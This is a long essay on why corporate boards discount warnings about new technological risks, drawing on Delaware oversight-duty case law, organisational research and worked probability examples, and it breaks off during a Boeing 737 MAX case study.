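# Why corporate boards underreact to new technological threats, and what that predicts for AI risk

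## What a board is expected to do about risk

A board of directors is the small group with final legal authority over a company. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, vote on the largest decisions, such as mergers, and oversee the managers who run everything else. Securities Law Blog's *Caremark Is Alive And Well* explains that directors generally don't have to approve or supervise most of what a company does. Risk is a partial exception. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira, 2025) describes the board as the part of the company responsible for overseeing risk. So a warning about something that could ruin the company, or badly hurt people outside it, should reach the directors, and they should respond sensibly.

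Critics say that corporate directors often fail at this, especially when the threat comes from a new technology and the people who understand it are engineers several levels below them. The companies building the most capable AI systems also have boards, so the criticism matters for AI risk if it is correct. To judge it, readers need to know something about what directors can see and what the law requires of them.

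### What directors can see

Most directors of a large company, unlike its managers, don't work there full time. They are outside directors, meaning board members who are not employees or managers of the company, and they typically have another career or seats on other boards. The board meets every few weeks or months, reads papers that management has prepared, and hears presentations from executives. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) cites minutes from at least five board meetings in 2014 at Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, one each in January, February, March, April and September.

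Boards delegate some of their work to committees, small groups of directors who each handle one subject, such as the accounts or executive pay, and report back to the full board. The health care company Caremark agreed to set up such a committee in the 1990s, after it had pleaded guilty to mail fraud. The committee would have four directors, at least two of them from outside management, and would meet at least four times a year and report to the full board every six months (Allen, 1996, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*). Even under this improved arrangement, a problem that surfaced a week after a report could wait about half a year for the full board's attention unless someone, usually a manager, decided it was urgent.

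Outside directors can try to reduce this dependence by hiring their own advisers or asking to hear from staff below the chief executive. But they have to suspect a problem before they know what to ask, and most of the information that would make them suspicious also comes from management. Courts accept some of this as unavoidable. Allen, the judge in the Caremark case, wrote that it would be absurd to require directors to hold detailed information about every part of a large enterprise, and the Delaware Supreme Court quoted that passage with approval in 2019.

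### The duty, step by step

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's judges have written most of the law on directors' duties. They start from the business judgment rule, under which a court will not second-guess a decision that a board made rationally, even if it went badly. Delaware Litigation's *Caremark Claim Dismissed per Rule 23.1 Due to Mere Bald Assertions* (2006) describes a typical case, in which the court dismissed a claim against directors who had built a full set of audit systems, even though the systems failed to catch the misconduct. The rule makes sense because judges see a decision only after it has gone wrong, and directors held liable for every bad outcome would stop taking risks that shareholders want them to take.

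That protects boards that make decisions, but it is less clear how to treat a board that made no decision because nobody told it there was a problem. This was the question in the Caremark case. Prosecutors had accused the company of paying doctors to refer patients to it, including patients on government insurance. Fines and settlements came to about $250 million, and shareholders sued to make the directors repay it. Nobody claimed that the directors had ordered the payments. Allen concluded that directors nonetheless have a duty to try in good faith to ensure that reporting systems exist. He wrote that these systems should bring "timely, accurate information" to senior managers and the board (quoted in McLaughlin and McGovern, 2020, *Corporate Litigation*). Lawyers call this the Caremark duty or, more plainly, the oversight duty.

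Allen also thought that Caremark's directors had very probably met the standard. Lawyers had advised them that the contracts were legal, outside auditors had found no material weakness in the company's controls, and the company had kept tightening its rules as the investigation went on. The directors had failed to predict how severe the consequences would be, but Allen thought that neither this failure nor the size of the bill suggested a breach of duty.

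Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) turned this into a test. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines because employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering. Directors can breach the oversight duty in two ways:

- They completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring a red flag, meaning a report that reaches them and signals lawbreaking or serious coming harm clearly enough that they must act. (How clear is clear enough became a central issue in the suits against Boeing.)

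AmSouth's directors had done neither, and they won.

Both routes require bad faith, which is a demanding standard. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) quotes a plain statement of it, that the directors "were conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs". Ervine's *Duty of Oversight* (2026) distinguishes this from gross negligence, which is very serious carelessness without that knowledge. Directors seldom record in the minutes that they decided to ignore a problem, so judges have to infer their state of mind from other evidence. According to Shapira, judges look at how central the risk was to the business, how closely earlier warnings matched the eventual harm, and how clear the legal obligation was. He adds that directors constantly receive reports of potential and emerging risks, and that the law does not expect them to act on every one.

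The bad-faith requirement matters so much because many companies' charters have a clause, allowed by Delaware law, that excuses directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, including gross negligence. Caremark's charter had such a clause. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty, and *Stone v. Ritter* classed a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyalty, so directors can still be liable for that. If a board at a company with this clause listens to an engineer's warning, honestly misunderstands it and does nothing, its directors owe no damages, however large the disaster.

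The duty also applies much more readily to lawbreaking than to lawful business risks that turn out badly, a distinction that the SolarWinds litigation later tested. In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, dismissed an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors over billions of dollars lost on subprime mortgages.

### Getting a case into court

When directors fail in oversight, the company suffers the loss, so the right to sue belongs to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, and directors are reluctant to sue themselves. A derivative suit lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

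Before that can happen, the shareholder must either ask the board to bring the case or show that asking would be futile. Asking is futile if directors holding a majority of the votes could not consider the request impartially, because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves or are too close to somebody who does. The shareholder has to show this with specific facts before gaining the power to demand evidence and question witnesses. The main help available is a right to inspect certain company books and records. Even if the suit gets past this stage, the board can appoint a special committee of directors to investigate the claim, and the committee may then seek to have it dismissed, as Open Casebook's *Shareholder Litigation* describes.

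### Blue Bell's board and listeria

The Blue Bell case illustrates both the duty and the hurdle. The company made ice cream and little else. In early 2015, listeria bacteria spread from its plants into its products, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled everything it had on sale, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Short of cash, it then accepted an investment that diluted the existing shareholders. One of them, Jack Marchand, inspected the company's records and sued.

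The evidence he gathered, as Strine recounts it, starts in July 2009, when federal inspectors at the Texas plant saw condensation from a caramel pipe dripping into cartons. They returned ten months later and cited ten violations, including another drip. State inspectors in Alabama repeatedly found problems through 2014. Tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers had these results, but the board's minutes for 2014 contain nothing about listeria. The directors heard in April of "a good report" from the state's environmental regulator and in September that a sanitation audit "went well". On February 13, 2015, Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its samples. The board met six days later but did not discuss the finding until February 25, two days after a limited recall had begun.

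The lower court dismissed the case. Blue Bell had safety manuals, an outside laboratory and regular government inspections, and its managers reported to the board on operations, so the judge thought Marchand was complaining about how well the monitoring had worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, pointing out that the manuals, testing and inspections served management. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time set aside to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to give directors safety reports. If general discussion of operations were enough, every board would pass, because managers discuss operations at every meeting. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" to Blue Bell, so the board had to make some effort of its own to keep informed.

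The case nearly failed on the other requirement. Marchand had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's 15 votes, and the lower court had accepted his challenge to only seven. The eighth belonged to W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief whom the chief executive's father had hired as an assistant in 1981. The chief executive's family had also led the fundraising that put Rankin's name on a college building. The lower court had counted Rankin as independent because he once voted against the chief executive on a governance question. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that it is much easier to vote against someone than to sue him.

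These were allegations, and at that stage the judges had to draw every reasonable inference in Marchand's favour. They decided only that he could go on to gather evidence. Still, the minutes are hard to explain away, and King (2021), in *Marchand v. Barnhill's Impact on the Duty of Oversight*, calls the case the first successful Caremark claim.

No warning reached Blue Bell's directors until February 25, so before then they had none to underrate. Strine faulted the board for then leaving the response to management when it could have held emergency meetings. On March 25, when health authorities already suspected a link between the ice cream and infections in Kansas, the directors met and passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive and staff. The company recalled all its products almost four weeks later.

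### How seldom anyone reaches a verdict

Courts seemed more receptive to Caremark claims after *Marchand*. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-‘Marchand’ Caselaw* counts nine opinions on such claims in the following three years, four of which let the claim proceed. Those claims had only survived the first motion to dismiss, and a settlement usually followed. *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025) examined every Delaware Caremark decision since the doctrine began and concluded that the supposed revolution is "more rhetoric than reality", since it has changed what boards do but judges rarely impose liability.

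The case against the directors and officers of Meta, the owner of Facebook, has come closest to a verdict. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had acquired the data of 87 million Facebook users, and in 2019 Meta paid the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion to settle over the policies that allowed it. Shareholders accused the leadership of ignoring red flags about privacy. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court* reports that they also claimed the board had agreed to the $5 billion to shield Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, from personal liability.

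The trial opened on July 16, 2025 and was due to last eight days, but the parties settled after one, before Zuckerberg had testified. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) describes it as the first such case to reach trial, though Shiman, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2026, says only that it was perhaps the first Caremark trial involving a director of a public company. The Bloomberg Law article also says that no shareholder has ever won on a theory of total failure of oversight. The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion. They settled for $190 million, a little under 3 percent of that, and insurers paid it. The court approved the settlement in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Meta also agreed to strengthen its privacy monitoring and to make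 it harder to retaliate against employees who point out privacy failures. The term on retaliation may matter more than the money for whether warnings reach the board.

This makes court records poor evidence of whether boards underreact. A dismissal shows that a shareholder could not establish enough from the available documents, but the directors may still have weighed the risk badly. A settlement shows that both sides preferred a known sum to a verdict. The suits also nearly always follow disasters, so the case reports leave out boards that ignored a sound warning and got lucky, as well as boards that rightly ignored a false alarm.

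### New threats, and what it means to discount a warning

Listeria was a relatively easy risk to oversee. Scientists knew about the germ, laboratories could test for it, and inspectors visited the plants. A director with no training could have looked at ten positive results in a year and asked what was going on.

A new technological threat lacks most of this. With little or no history of losses, a board has no accident rate to look up, so any estimate of the danger rests on argument and on experiments that may not apply in practice. The technology also changes quickly, and a paper written for one quarterly meeting may be out of date by the next. Specialists hold the evidence, and since directors can't check it themselves, they end up judging the people who present it, who may disagree with each other. The warnings may also be wrong, since many alarms that specialists raise about new technology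 come to nothing, and a board that acted on all of them would waste a great deal of money.

Discounting a warning means giving it less weight in decisions than the evidence supports. Suppose an engineer tells the board that there is a 2 percent chance this year of a failure costing $5 billion, and that a $30 million fix would halve the chance. The fix would reduce the expected loss by $50 million, so the board should pay for it. If the directors have the estimate checked and the evidence supports only 0.5 percent, the fix is worth $12.5 million and declining it is reasonable, even if the failure happens the following month. The board discounts the warning if the evidence supports 2 percent but the directors act as though the chance were 0.5 percent or zero because the engineer is junior, the launch date is close, or nothing like it has happened before. Expected losses understate the case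 for acting when a failure would destroy the company or mostly harm outsiders.

Boards rarely get such a precise number, but they can nearly always find out more, and discounting is easiest for outsiders to detect when a board chooses not to. If $200,000 of testing would show whether the risk is 2 percent or 0.5 percent, and the answer would decide whether to spend the $30 million, then refusing the test is hard to defend on any view of the odds. It is also a sign of discounting when directors demand proof of an alarming report but accept a reassuring one on trust, or postpone a question without saying what evidence would settle it. A board that has reasonably declined to act can usually point to something it learned and give a reason based on the evidence or the cost.

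By this standard, Caremark's directors look fairly good despite the $250 million. They knew that the law was uncertain, the company told investors so in its 1992 annual report, and they had taken advice. Blue Bell's directors in March 2015 look worse, although a recall was already under way and they may have believed that managers had the outbreak under control. In both cases, the fair comparison is between what the directors did and what they knew, or could have learned by asking, on the day they met. Directors can fail this standard without acting in bad faith. If they sincerely discounted a warning, a Delaware court would have no ground to hold them liable.

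## How warnings lose weight on the way to a board decision

A technical warning goes through four stages before it can change what a company does. Someone on the staff discovers the danger, managers decide whether to pass it upward, directors discuss it, and then they decide what to do. At Blue Bell, the listeria results got as far as the managers. A warning can lose weight at any stage, and economists, psychologists and management researchers have studied all four. Hardly any of these researchers watched a board weigh an engineer's warning, though, so applying their results to boards takes some inference.

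### Staff who notice and say nothing

The employees closest to a problem often keep it to themselves. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000), a theoretical paper, argues that this is a feature of whole organisations and can't be explained by a few timid people. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken say employees keep quiet because they believe that speaking up will bring trouble or that it won't change anything. They also cite a magazine's survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

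Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin later interviewed 40 full-time employees from a range of industries. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* reports that 85 percent had kept quiet about a problem at work. Their concerns included ethics and how work was organised. According to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015), the third most common reason for silence was the belief that speaking up would make no difference.

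The 85 percent figure is the share of people who kept quiet about a concern at least once, but a board is affected by the share of concerns that go unraised. Someone who raised nineteen problems and kept quiet about the twentieth is still in the 85 percent. Forty interviews are also weak evidence about engineers who think a product might kill someone, since they may feel a stronger duty to speak. But an engineer worried about a new technology usually can't point to a past accident, which makes it easier to expect that nobody will listen.

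### What managers pass on

Once the chief executive knows about a problem, it may seem obvious that he should tell the board, which could help. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a model in which he has a rational motive to keep it to himself. The directors in the model do two jobs. They advise the chief executive, which he likes because good advice makes the company more valuable. They also monitor him, which means that they sometimes overrule him, and he dislikes that. They do both jobs better when they know more, and they depend on him for most of what they know. The model has four steps:

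1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be. Monitoring costs an independent board less, so it monitors harder.
2. The chief executive learns something about the company's options. Sometimes the directors learn it too. Otherwise only he knows, and he decides whether to tell them.
3. The directors gather some information of their own and choose how hard to monitor.
4. Either the monitoring succeeds and the directors impose the project they prefer, or it fails and the chief executive picks, after hearing their advice.

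In an invented example, a chief executive values keeping control at 50 and good advice at 10, but he can use the advice only if he keeps control. With a strict board, telling the directors what he knows raises the chance that they overrule him from 20 to 50 percent. He loses 15 in expected control and gains 5 in expected advice, so he says nothing. With a friendly board, the chance rises only from 5 to 10 percent. He loses 2.5 in expected control and gains 9 in expected advice, so he tells them.

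Adams and Ferreira conclude that a chief executive will not share such information with a board that is too independent, so shareholders can be better off with a friendlier one. They argue that the board would struggle to punish concealment because directors spend so little time at the company that they may not know what information to ask for. Directors therefore can't easily tell a chief executive who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report.

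The model is about information in general, but the problem it describes seems especially bad for serious safety warnings. Unlike good news, a warning may lead directors to delay a launch or start asking to see the engineers, which is the kind of interference the chief executive wants to avoid.

Some evidence supports the trade-off. In *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) studied companies where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main board committees. These boards monitored better. They gave chief executives less excess pay, tied dismissals more closely to performance, and tolerated less earnings manipulation. But they also gave weaker strategic advice. That fits the model, although committee work may have left these directors too little time to advise.

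The chief executive may not have the full picture either. *Set up for a Fall*, which draws on surveys of US chief executives, other top managers and directors between 2001 and 2007, reports that chief executives who received a lot of flattery and agreement were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. The paper also links that persistence to continued poor results and, possibly, a greater chance of dismissal. Managers who try to please the chief executive may therefore harm him, and a board that questions him closely could still get a sincere but incomplete answer.

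Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) found in *When are outside directors effective?* that adding outside directors improved a company's performance where they could easily learn about the company, and worsened it where learning was hard. They used new US rules, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, that forced some companies to add outsiders. A simple comparison of companies with many and few outsiders wouldn't show the outsiders' effect, because a struggling company may add them in response to its troubles.

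A 2007 draft paper by Duchin and colleagues used data on 2,897 companies. It treated information about a company as hard to get if few stock analysts followed the company, or if their forecasts disagreed or were often wrong. Raising the outsiders' share of the board by ten percentage points increased the return on assets (earnings divided by assets) by 2.9 points where information was easy to get and cut it by 3.9 points where it was hard to get. These figures may have changed before publication. The effects are also very large for a change of about one seat on an average ten-member board, so I trust their direction more than their size.

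The draft also assumes that the rules affected these companies only through their boards. And it measures how predictable earnings are, which is only a rough stand-in for how hard the technology is to understand. Still, if only a company's own engineers can assess its main risks, the company looks more like the costly group.

### What a board should infer from silence

Directors rarely know how much never reaches them, and a small calculation shows why that matters. In this invented example, a threat has a 2 percent chance of being real. Staff raise a warning 90 percent of the time if it is real and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. Three layers of management separate staff from the board, and each passes a warning on 60 percent of the time. The real numbers must vary a great deal between companies.

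Three layers at 60 percent let through 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, of warnings. The board therefore hears about a real threat only 19 percent of the time. If there is no threat, it still hears a false alarm about 2 percent of the time. When it hears nothing, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence) gives the chance that the threat is real:

(0.02 × 0.806) / (0.02 × 0.806 + 0.98 × 0.978) ≈ 1.7 percent

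So the directors should learn almost nothing from the silence. But suppose they assume that every warning the staff raise gets through to them. Then they will calculate:

(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.2 percent

The directors' estimate is about seven times too low, even though nobody lied to them and each manager passed on more warnings than he stopped. An error that large can change the decision. In the earlier case, a $30 million fix would halve the chance of a $5 billion failure. If that chance is 1.7 percent, the fix is worth about $41 million and the board should buy it. But the directors think the chance is 0.2 percent, which makes the fix look worth less than $6 million, so they will turn it down.

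The calculation assumes that managers stop real warnings and false alarms at the same rate. They may stop a larger share of false alarms, since part of their job is to weed out mistakes, or a larger share of real warnings, if they fear the board's reaction to a serious problem. The table compares these possibilities.

| How warnings reach the board | Real threats the board hears about | Chance the threat is real after a warning | Chance the threat is real after silence |
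|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from staff | 90% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Three layers, each passing on 60% | 19% | 16% | 1.7% |
| Three layers, each passing on 80% of real warnings and 40% of false ones | 46% | 60% | 1.1% |
| Three layers, each passing on 50% of real warnings and 60% of false ones | 11% | 10% | 1.8% |

Skilled managers make the warnings that reach the board much more believable, which is a good reason to have them, but they still stop nearly half of the real ones. Letting staff go straight to the board avoids that loss, but five in six of the warnings the board hears will then be false, and directors who meet every month or two can't investigate many of them. In all three cases with managers in between, a board that hears nothing should keep its estimate close to the original 2 percent, or at least above 1 percent.

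### Doubts that directors keep to themselves

A warning that reaches the boardroom can still go undiscussed. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes PEERS, a small Denver group that campaigned in the 1990s to legalise needle exchange for drug users. After the city council voted against it, one outspoken board member proposed running an exchange illegally. The other eight were uncomfortable with breaking the law, but none of them objected during months of meetings about how to do it. When the vice president, Mary Seawell, finally spoke up, several others quickly agreed with her.

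Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people in a group privately doubt something but each stays quiet because the others seem to be in favour. For *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, Westphal and Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors of more than 200 medium-sized US public companies. When a company was doing badly, its outside directors tended to underestimate how many colleagues shared their concerns about its strategy. That made them less likely to raise those concerns in meetings and the board less likely to change course.

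The problem was worse on boards whose outside directors had different backgrounds and few friendships with one another. This is a little awkward for reformers, who often want directors with varied experience and no close ties. Friendship seems to have made dissent easier here, although people usually blame a board's silence on too much closeness. That may be true only up to a point, since the Blue Bell case also showed that loyalty can make it hard to act against someone. An engineer on a board of financiers might be especially likely to think nobody else shares her worry.

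Westphal and Bednar measured directors' doubts about strategy after poor results that every director could see in the accounts. Doubts about a technical risk are probably harder to voice, because a director who isn't an expert may worry about looking foolish. But the survey doesn't show that the directors who kept quiet were right, and sticking to a strategy through a bad year may be sensible. Either way, Westphal's suggested remedies are easy to try. A board can appoint someone to argue the opposite side, or have directors write down their concerns anonymously for the chair to read out.

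Some directors resign when they expect trouble. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010), in *The dark side of outside directors*, found that a company tended to perform worse after an outside director left unexpectedly, and was more likely to suffer an extreme fall in its share price or have to correct its accounts. They argue that directors who foresee bad news have an incentive to resign, to protect their reputations and avoid the extra work. If so, a board can lose the director most worried about a problem shortly before having to deal with it.

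### Decisions when nothing has gone wrong yet

Even directors who discuss a warning openly may discount it because, for example, the company has launched a dozen times with the same fault and nothing bad has happened. Researchers call such a launch a near miss if only luck prevented a disaster.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions on a space mission had led to success, a near miss or failure. Raters judged the manager about as favorably after a near miss as after a success, and more harshly after a failure, though the near miss had avoided failure by luck. In a second set of experiments, the researchers gave everyone data on failures but told only some people about earlier near misses. Those people felt safer and chose the riskier option more often.

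People who worry less about a fault after near misses may be reasoning correctly. If a fault occurs several times without doing harm, that is some evidence that it's less dangerous than people feared. Suppose directors think a fault has either a 10 percent or a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster each time it occurs, and they consider the two equally likely. Their average estimate is 20 percent, and after three harmless occurrences it should fall to about 16 percent. So a near miss justifies a little reassurance about what the fault will do, but if it is also the first sign that the fault exists, the estimate of total risk should go up.

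Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but thought it didn't account for what they saw. People who knew about the near misses did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. They felt less at risk and acted on that feeling. This is close to a pure case of discounting a warning, because the decision can change even when the estimate does not. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin later tied the effect to how people interpret the event. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

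Companies with a lot at stake might be more careful than people in an experiment, and US airlines largely are. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) puts the risk of flying at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. Airlines improved their safety after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, but The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that they learned from near misses only when there were obvious signs of major risk. They paid attention to fires and to ice on the wings, which had caused crashes before. They paid less attention to problems that had not yet caused a crash, such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should have stopped (Claims Journal, *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses*, 2016).

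Madsen says that airlines watch near misses more closely than any other industry, yet they still neglected the kinds that had not yet caused an accident. This is probably the most useful finding here for new technologies, because all their near misses are of that kind at first.

Sometimes a risk gets no weight because nobody thinks of it. *Neglected risks, financial innovation, and financial fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2011) models this for investors and the financial firms that sell to them. An asset can end up in one of three states: growth, a downturn or a recession. Growth is the most likely and pays the most, while a recession is the least likely and pays the least. People consider only the two most likely states and divide all the probability between them, which the paper calls local thinking.

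Suppose an asset pays $120 if the economy grows, $80 in a downturn and $40 in a recession, and the chances of these are 89, 6 and 5 percent. A local thinker forgets the recession and so puts the chance of growth at 94 percent and of a downturn at 6 percent. Now a firm wants to sell part of the asset's income as a perfectly safe bond. It can safely promise $40, because the asset always pays at least that much. But the firm and its customers both think the worst case is $80, so it promises $80. In a recession, the bondholders will get half of what they were promised.

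Then mildly bad news arrives. Such news appears 45 percent of the time before growth, 60 percent before a downturn and 90 percent before a recession. It raises the true chance of a recession from 5 to 9 percent, which makes a recession more likely than a downturn. So the local thinker now considers growth and recession but not a downturn, and puts the chance of a recession at 10 percent, up from zero. Investors who thought they owned safe bonds rush to sell them.

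A board that plans around an expected case and a moderately bad one could make the same mistake with a catastrophe that has a 2 percent chance of happening. It would treat the catastrophe as impossible and commit more to the product than it otherwise would. The model also predicts that the board will react sharply, perhaps too sharply, once an incident brings the threat to mind. By then the company may have sold the product to many people.

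Gennaioli and colleagues motivate the model with three episodes in finance, including the collapse of mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008. They chose episodes in which the neglected risk materialized, so the examples illustrate the model but don't test it. Evidence from finance also can't show how often boards plan this way.

### Expert directors and strong risk managers

Reformers often propose putting people on the board who understand the technology. After two of its planes crashed, Boeing set up a board safety committee with expert members. US regulators proposed, then dropped, a rule requiring companies to disclose which directors know about cybersecurity. Much of the relevant evidence comes from banks, where the 2007–2008 financial crisis tested every board at about the same time.

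Having more experts on a board doesn't necessarily protect a company. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. These banks performed at most slightly better than others before the crisis and clearly worse during it. The 2010 version of the paper reported that the effect on performance during the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

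Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked at the staff whose job is to control risk. They built an index of how strong and independent those staff were at each bank, and found that banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, a smaller risk of extreme losses and better returns during it. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, they found that banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. Careful banks might both hire strong risk managers and avoid risk for some other reason, but the result held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and tried to allow for the possibility that a bank's risk also affects its controls.

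The two findings are compatible. A financial expert can understand a complicated bet well enough to want it, especially if shareholders keep the gains and others bear part of the losses. Minton and colleagues think the expert directors supported the extra risk. A chief risk officer with real authority has the job of warning the board about risk, and others would notice if she stopped doing it. So whether a director could understand a warning may matter less than whether anyone has the duty to raise it and the standing to make the board listen.

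Expertise does seem to help with narrower tasks. Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, found that independent directors with experience in the company's industry reduced earnings manipulation when they sat on the audit committee and excess chief executive pay when they sat on the pay committee. These directors knew what to look for. An expert in an established technology may be less help with a threat the industry hasn't seen, and could be too confident that it won't happen.

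The bank results also depend heavily on one crisis. All 74 banks went through the same collapse in house prices, so they aren't independent tests. If house prices had kept rising longer, the banks with expert directors might have looked well run.

### Hindsight and the alarms nobody counts

The same doubt applies to the whole idea that boards underreact, because people study warnings after disasters, when they already know which ones were right. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. He told some groups how the war had ended, giving each a different ending. People who were told an ending tended to rate it as more likely than people who were told none. The effect remained even when he asked them to answer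 as if they didn't know the ending.

Someone who reads an engineer's memo after the explosion is in the same position as those groups. The memo will seem clearer to that reader than it did to a director who read it beforehand along with forty other pages. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* states that before an accident, "near misses look to most people like false alarms".

Hindsight biases people's judgment of a case, and the cases they see are also a biased sample. Take 1,000 companies in the position of the worked example. Twenty face a real threat, and staff at 18 of them raise a warning. Staff also raise one at 98 of the 980 companies that face no threat. Suppose every board ignores every warning and every real threat leads to a disaster. An investigator who starts from the 20 disasters will find an ignored warning before 18 of them, and the boards will look reckless. She won't hear about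 the 98 companies where the board ignored a warning and no disaster followed.

But those 98 boards may still have been wrong to ignore the warning. When it arrived, each company had an 18 in 116 chance of disaster, or about 16 percent. If a disaster would cost $5 billion and a fix would halve its chance, the fix is worth buying at any price up to about $390 million. On these figures, all 116 boards were wrong if the fix cost $30 million and right if it cost $500 million, whether or not a disaster followed. (Including harm to outsiders would change the sums.) To judge whether boards underreact, we need to know what acting would have cost as well as how many warnings were false alarms.

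Some of the research avoids these problems better than case studies do. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments largely avoid them because the researchers controlled what people knew and what happened. Their first experiment also shows a bias related to hindsight bias, since raters judged a failure harshly and a near miss leniently although luck had separated the two. The same habit of judging decisions by their outcomes may make boards complacent before a disaster and make them look foolish after it. Neither Duchin and colleagues nor Westphal and Bednar chose companies for having failed, but both studies looked at performance or strategy rather than safety. Madsen and colleagues studied near misses whether or not a crash followed, so theirs is the closest field evidence on warnings about physical danger. Ellul and Yerramilli measured risk controls before the crisis, but researchers study that crisis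 because it happened.

These studies make it plausible that warnings lose weight inside companies and show some of the ways this happens, but they don't measure how often boards wrongly dismiss sound warnings. Estimating that would require board papers from many companies that received similar warnings, including companies where nothing went wrong, and reviewers who judged the papers without knowing the outcomes. Companies rarely publish such papers, and without a disaster there is seldom a lawsuit that would make them public.

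## Boeing before and after its board reform

Boeing is an exception. Its shareholders have twice sued its directors over airplane safety, and both times they obtained board papers before suing, including more than 44,000 documents in the first case. Judge Morgan Zurn let the first suit proceed in 2021 and dismissed the second in 2026. Between the two rulings, Boeing rebuilt the way its board oversees safety. Both rulings were on motions to dismiss, so Zurn took her facts from the shareholders' complaints and the company's records, and no trial has tested them.

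### The software and its single sensor

Around 2010 Boeing was losing ground to a fuel-efficient Airbus plane. A new plane could take a decade to develop, so Boeing chose to put larger engines on its existing 737. The board approved this plane, the 737 MAX, in August 2011. According to three people at the meeting, the directors asked about the schedule, the choice of engine and the contracts with customers, but none asked how the new engines would affect safety (Zurn, 2021, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*).

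The larger engines had to sit differently on the wings, which made the plane's nose tend to rise too far in flight. Changes to the plane's shape didn't solve this, so engineers added software called MCAS. A sensor on the outside of the plane measured the angle at which the plane met the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down, and could do this repeatedly.

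At first MCAS acted only when it detected both a high angle of attack and a strong vertical acceleration. After test flights in 2016, Boeing let it act on the angle alone, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when nothing was wrong. Birds, lightning and ice were among the known causes of sensor failure.

Some of Boeing's engineers saw the danger and in 2013 proposed a feature that would detect false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. Boeing's analysis later found that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but the company then assumed that pilots would respond within four. Boeing also wanted pilots to switch to the MAX after a course on a tablet computer, without time in a simulator. Its chief technical pilot pressed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation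 regulator, to leave MCAS out of the agency's report on training, and the manuals for US airlines didn't properly describe the system.

None of this reached the directors. Boeing had an internal body that reviewed safety concerns, but it ranked below the most senior executives and had no link to the board. In the summer of 2018, a senior engineer at the MAX factory wrote to the head of the 737 program that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. He was worried about exhausted workers and production pressure rather than MCAS, but his warning did not reach the board either.

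### What directors heard after the first crash

On October 29, 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA quickly estimated that MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years if Boeing didn't correct it, and Boeing's own assessment agreed. At that rate, the chance of another crash within the next 19 weeks was between 11 and 17 percent.

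The directors seem never to have received that estimate. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first wrote to them about the crash a week later. In half a page, he called the MAX fleet safe and didn't mention MCAS. On November 12 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. One director, Arthur Collins, forwarded a summary to Muilenburg and said he expected him to brief the board. Muilenburg told the directors that the article was "categorically false" and blamed the crew.

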